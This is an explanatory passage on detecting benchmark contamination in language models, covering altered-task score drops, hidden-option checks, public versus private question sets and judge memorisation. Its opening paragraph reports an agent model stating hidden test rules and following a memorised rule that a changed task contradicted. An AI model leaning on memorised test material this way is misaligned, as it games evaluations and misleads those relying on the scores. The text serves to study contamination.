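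Memorised test material can also show up when a deployed model works as an agent. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi K3.1 Pro tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose hidden tests sometimes check rules that aren't in the instructions. While working, the model stated at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A prompted judge identified these cases, and a capable model could guess some rules from general knowledge. In an earlier report that Qin and colleagues cite, Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which guessing does not explain well.

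### Changing the questions

Most developers don't publish their training data, and many models never reproduce any of it verbatim. Researchers therefore often change the test questions and check whether scores drop. A model that can solve the problem should still answer correctly after the change, while one that has memorised the answer may not.

Qin and colleagues ran two deployed models on 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE and on altered versions from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the solutions and tests to match.

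| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Both drops are large, but they don't prove memorisation. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects, which limits contamination. The models may have had heavy practice on similar tasks, or the altered tasks may be harder. Testing a model that had certainly seen neither version could show how much harder they are, but the comparison doesn't include one. The drops differ by only 2.5 points, which is too little to show which model relies more on familiarity with the originals. Kimi also stays ahead on the altered tasks, so the changes don't affect the ranking.

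*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) made a milder change, rewording 100 MMLU questions so that they referred to things indirectly. The average score of six models fell by 7.0 points, with a drop of 19.8 points in both law and ethics. However, the 100 questions were spread across six subjects, so the law and ethics figures are each based on roughly 17 questions. Indirect references can also make a question harder for anyone.

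Another check hides one of the answer options and asks the model to fill it in. A model that has memorised the question can supply the missing text, which is often hard to work out from the question alone. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option correctly much less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks. Some correct guesses on the new questions probably came from patterns in the options, so a correct guess doesn't always mean the model has memorised the question.

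Different checks can give very different estimates of contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a search for matching text classed 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated, while the hidden-option check flagged an average of 72.5% across the six models. Both methods identified the same subject areas as most affected. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to a model and stages of training.

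### Public and private questions

A tester can also publish some questions, keep the rest private and compare each model's scores on the two sets. If models have memorised the published questions, they should do better on those. Artificial Analysis compared the Net Scores of 86 models in this way when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. The public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

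If the two sets are equally difficult, this result rules out a large, widespread advantage from publishing the questions. It doesn't rule out memorisation by individual models. If one model had gained 8 points on the public questions by memorising them, the average difference across 86 models would have changed by only 0.09 points. The correlation of 0.991 doesn't rule it out either. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, public scores would still typically differ by about 4 points from the values predicted from private scores. Checking a single model requires looking at the gap between its own public and private scores, and at that gap's margin of error.

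A small gap also doesn't rule out anything that raises both scores equally, such as practice on similar questions or leaks of the private ones. Testers have to send private questions to a provider's service to use them, so keeping them private depends partly on how the provider handles that data. If the public questions are harder, the extra difficulty could hide a benefit from memorisation. The published questions will have had more time to enter the training data of later models, so the check needs repeating.

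AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, so it is meant to measure recall of facts a model has learned, such as a court's decision described in a law textbook. But a model that memorised the published question and its answer may be unable to answer other questions about the case.

None of these experiments tests whether judges favour an answer because they have memorised the reference. Preference leakage is a different effect, in which a judge favours models trained on answers from that judge or a related model. A judge that had memorised a reference might prefer an answer that shares its wording over an equally good answer worded differently. To test this, researchers could write both kinds of answer to public and private questions of equal difficulty, and have people confirm that the answers were equally good. A stronger preference for the reference's wording on the public questions would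 be evidence that the judge was relying on memory.
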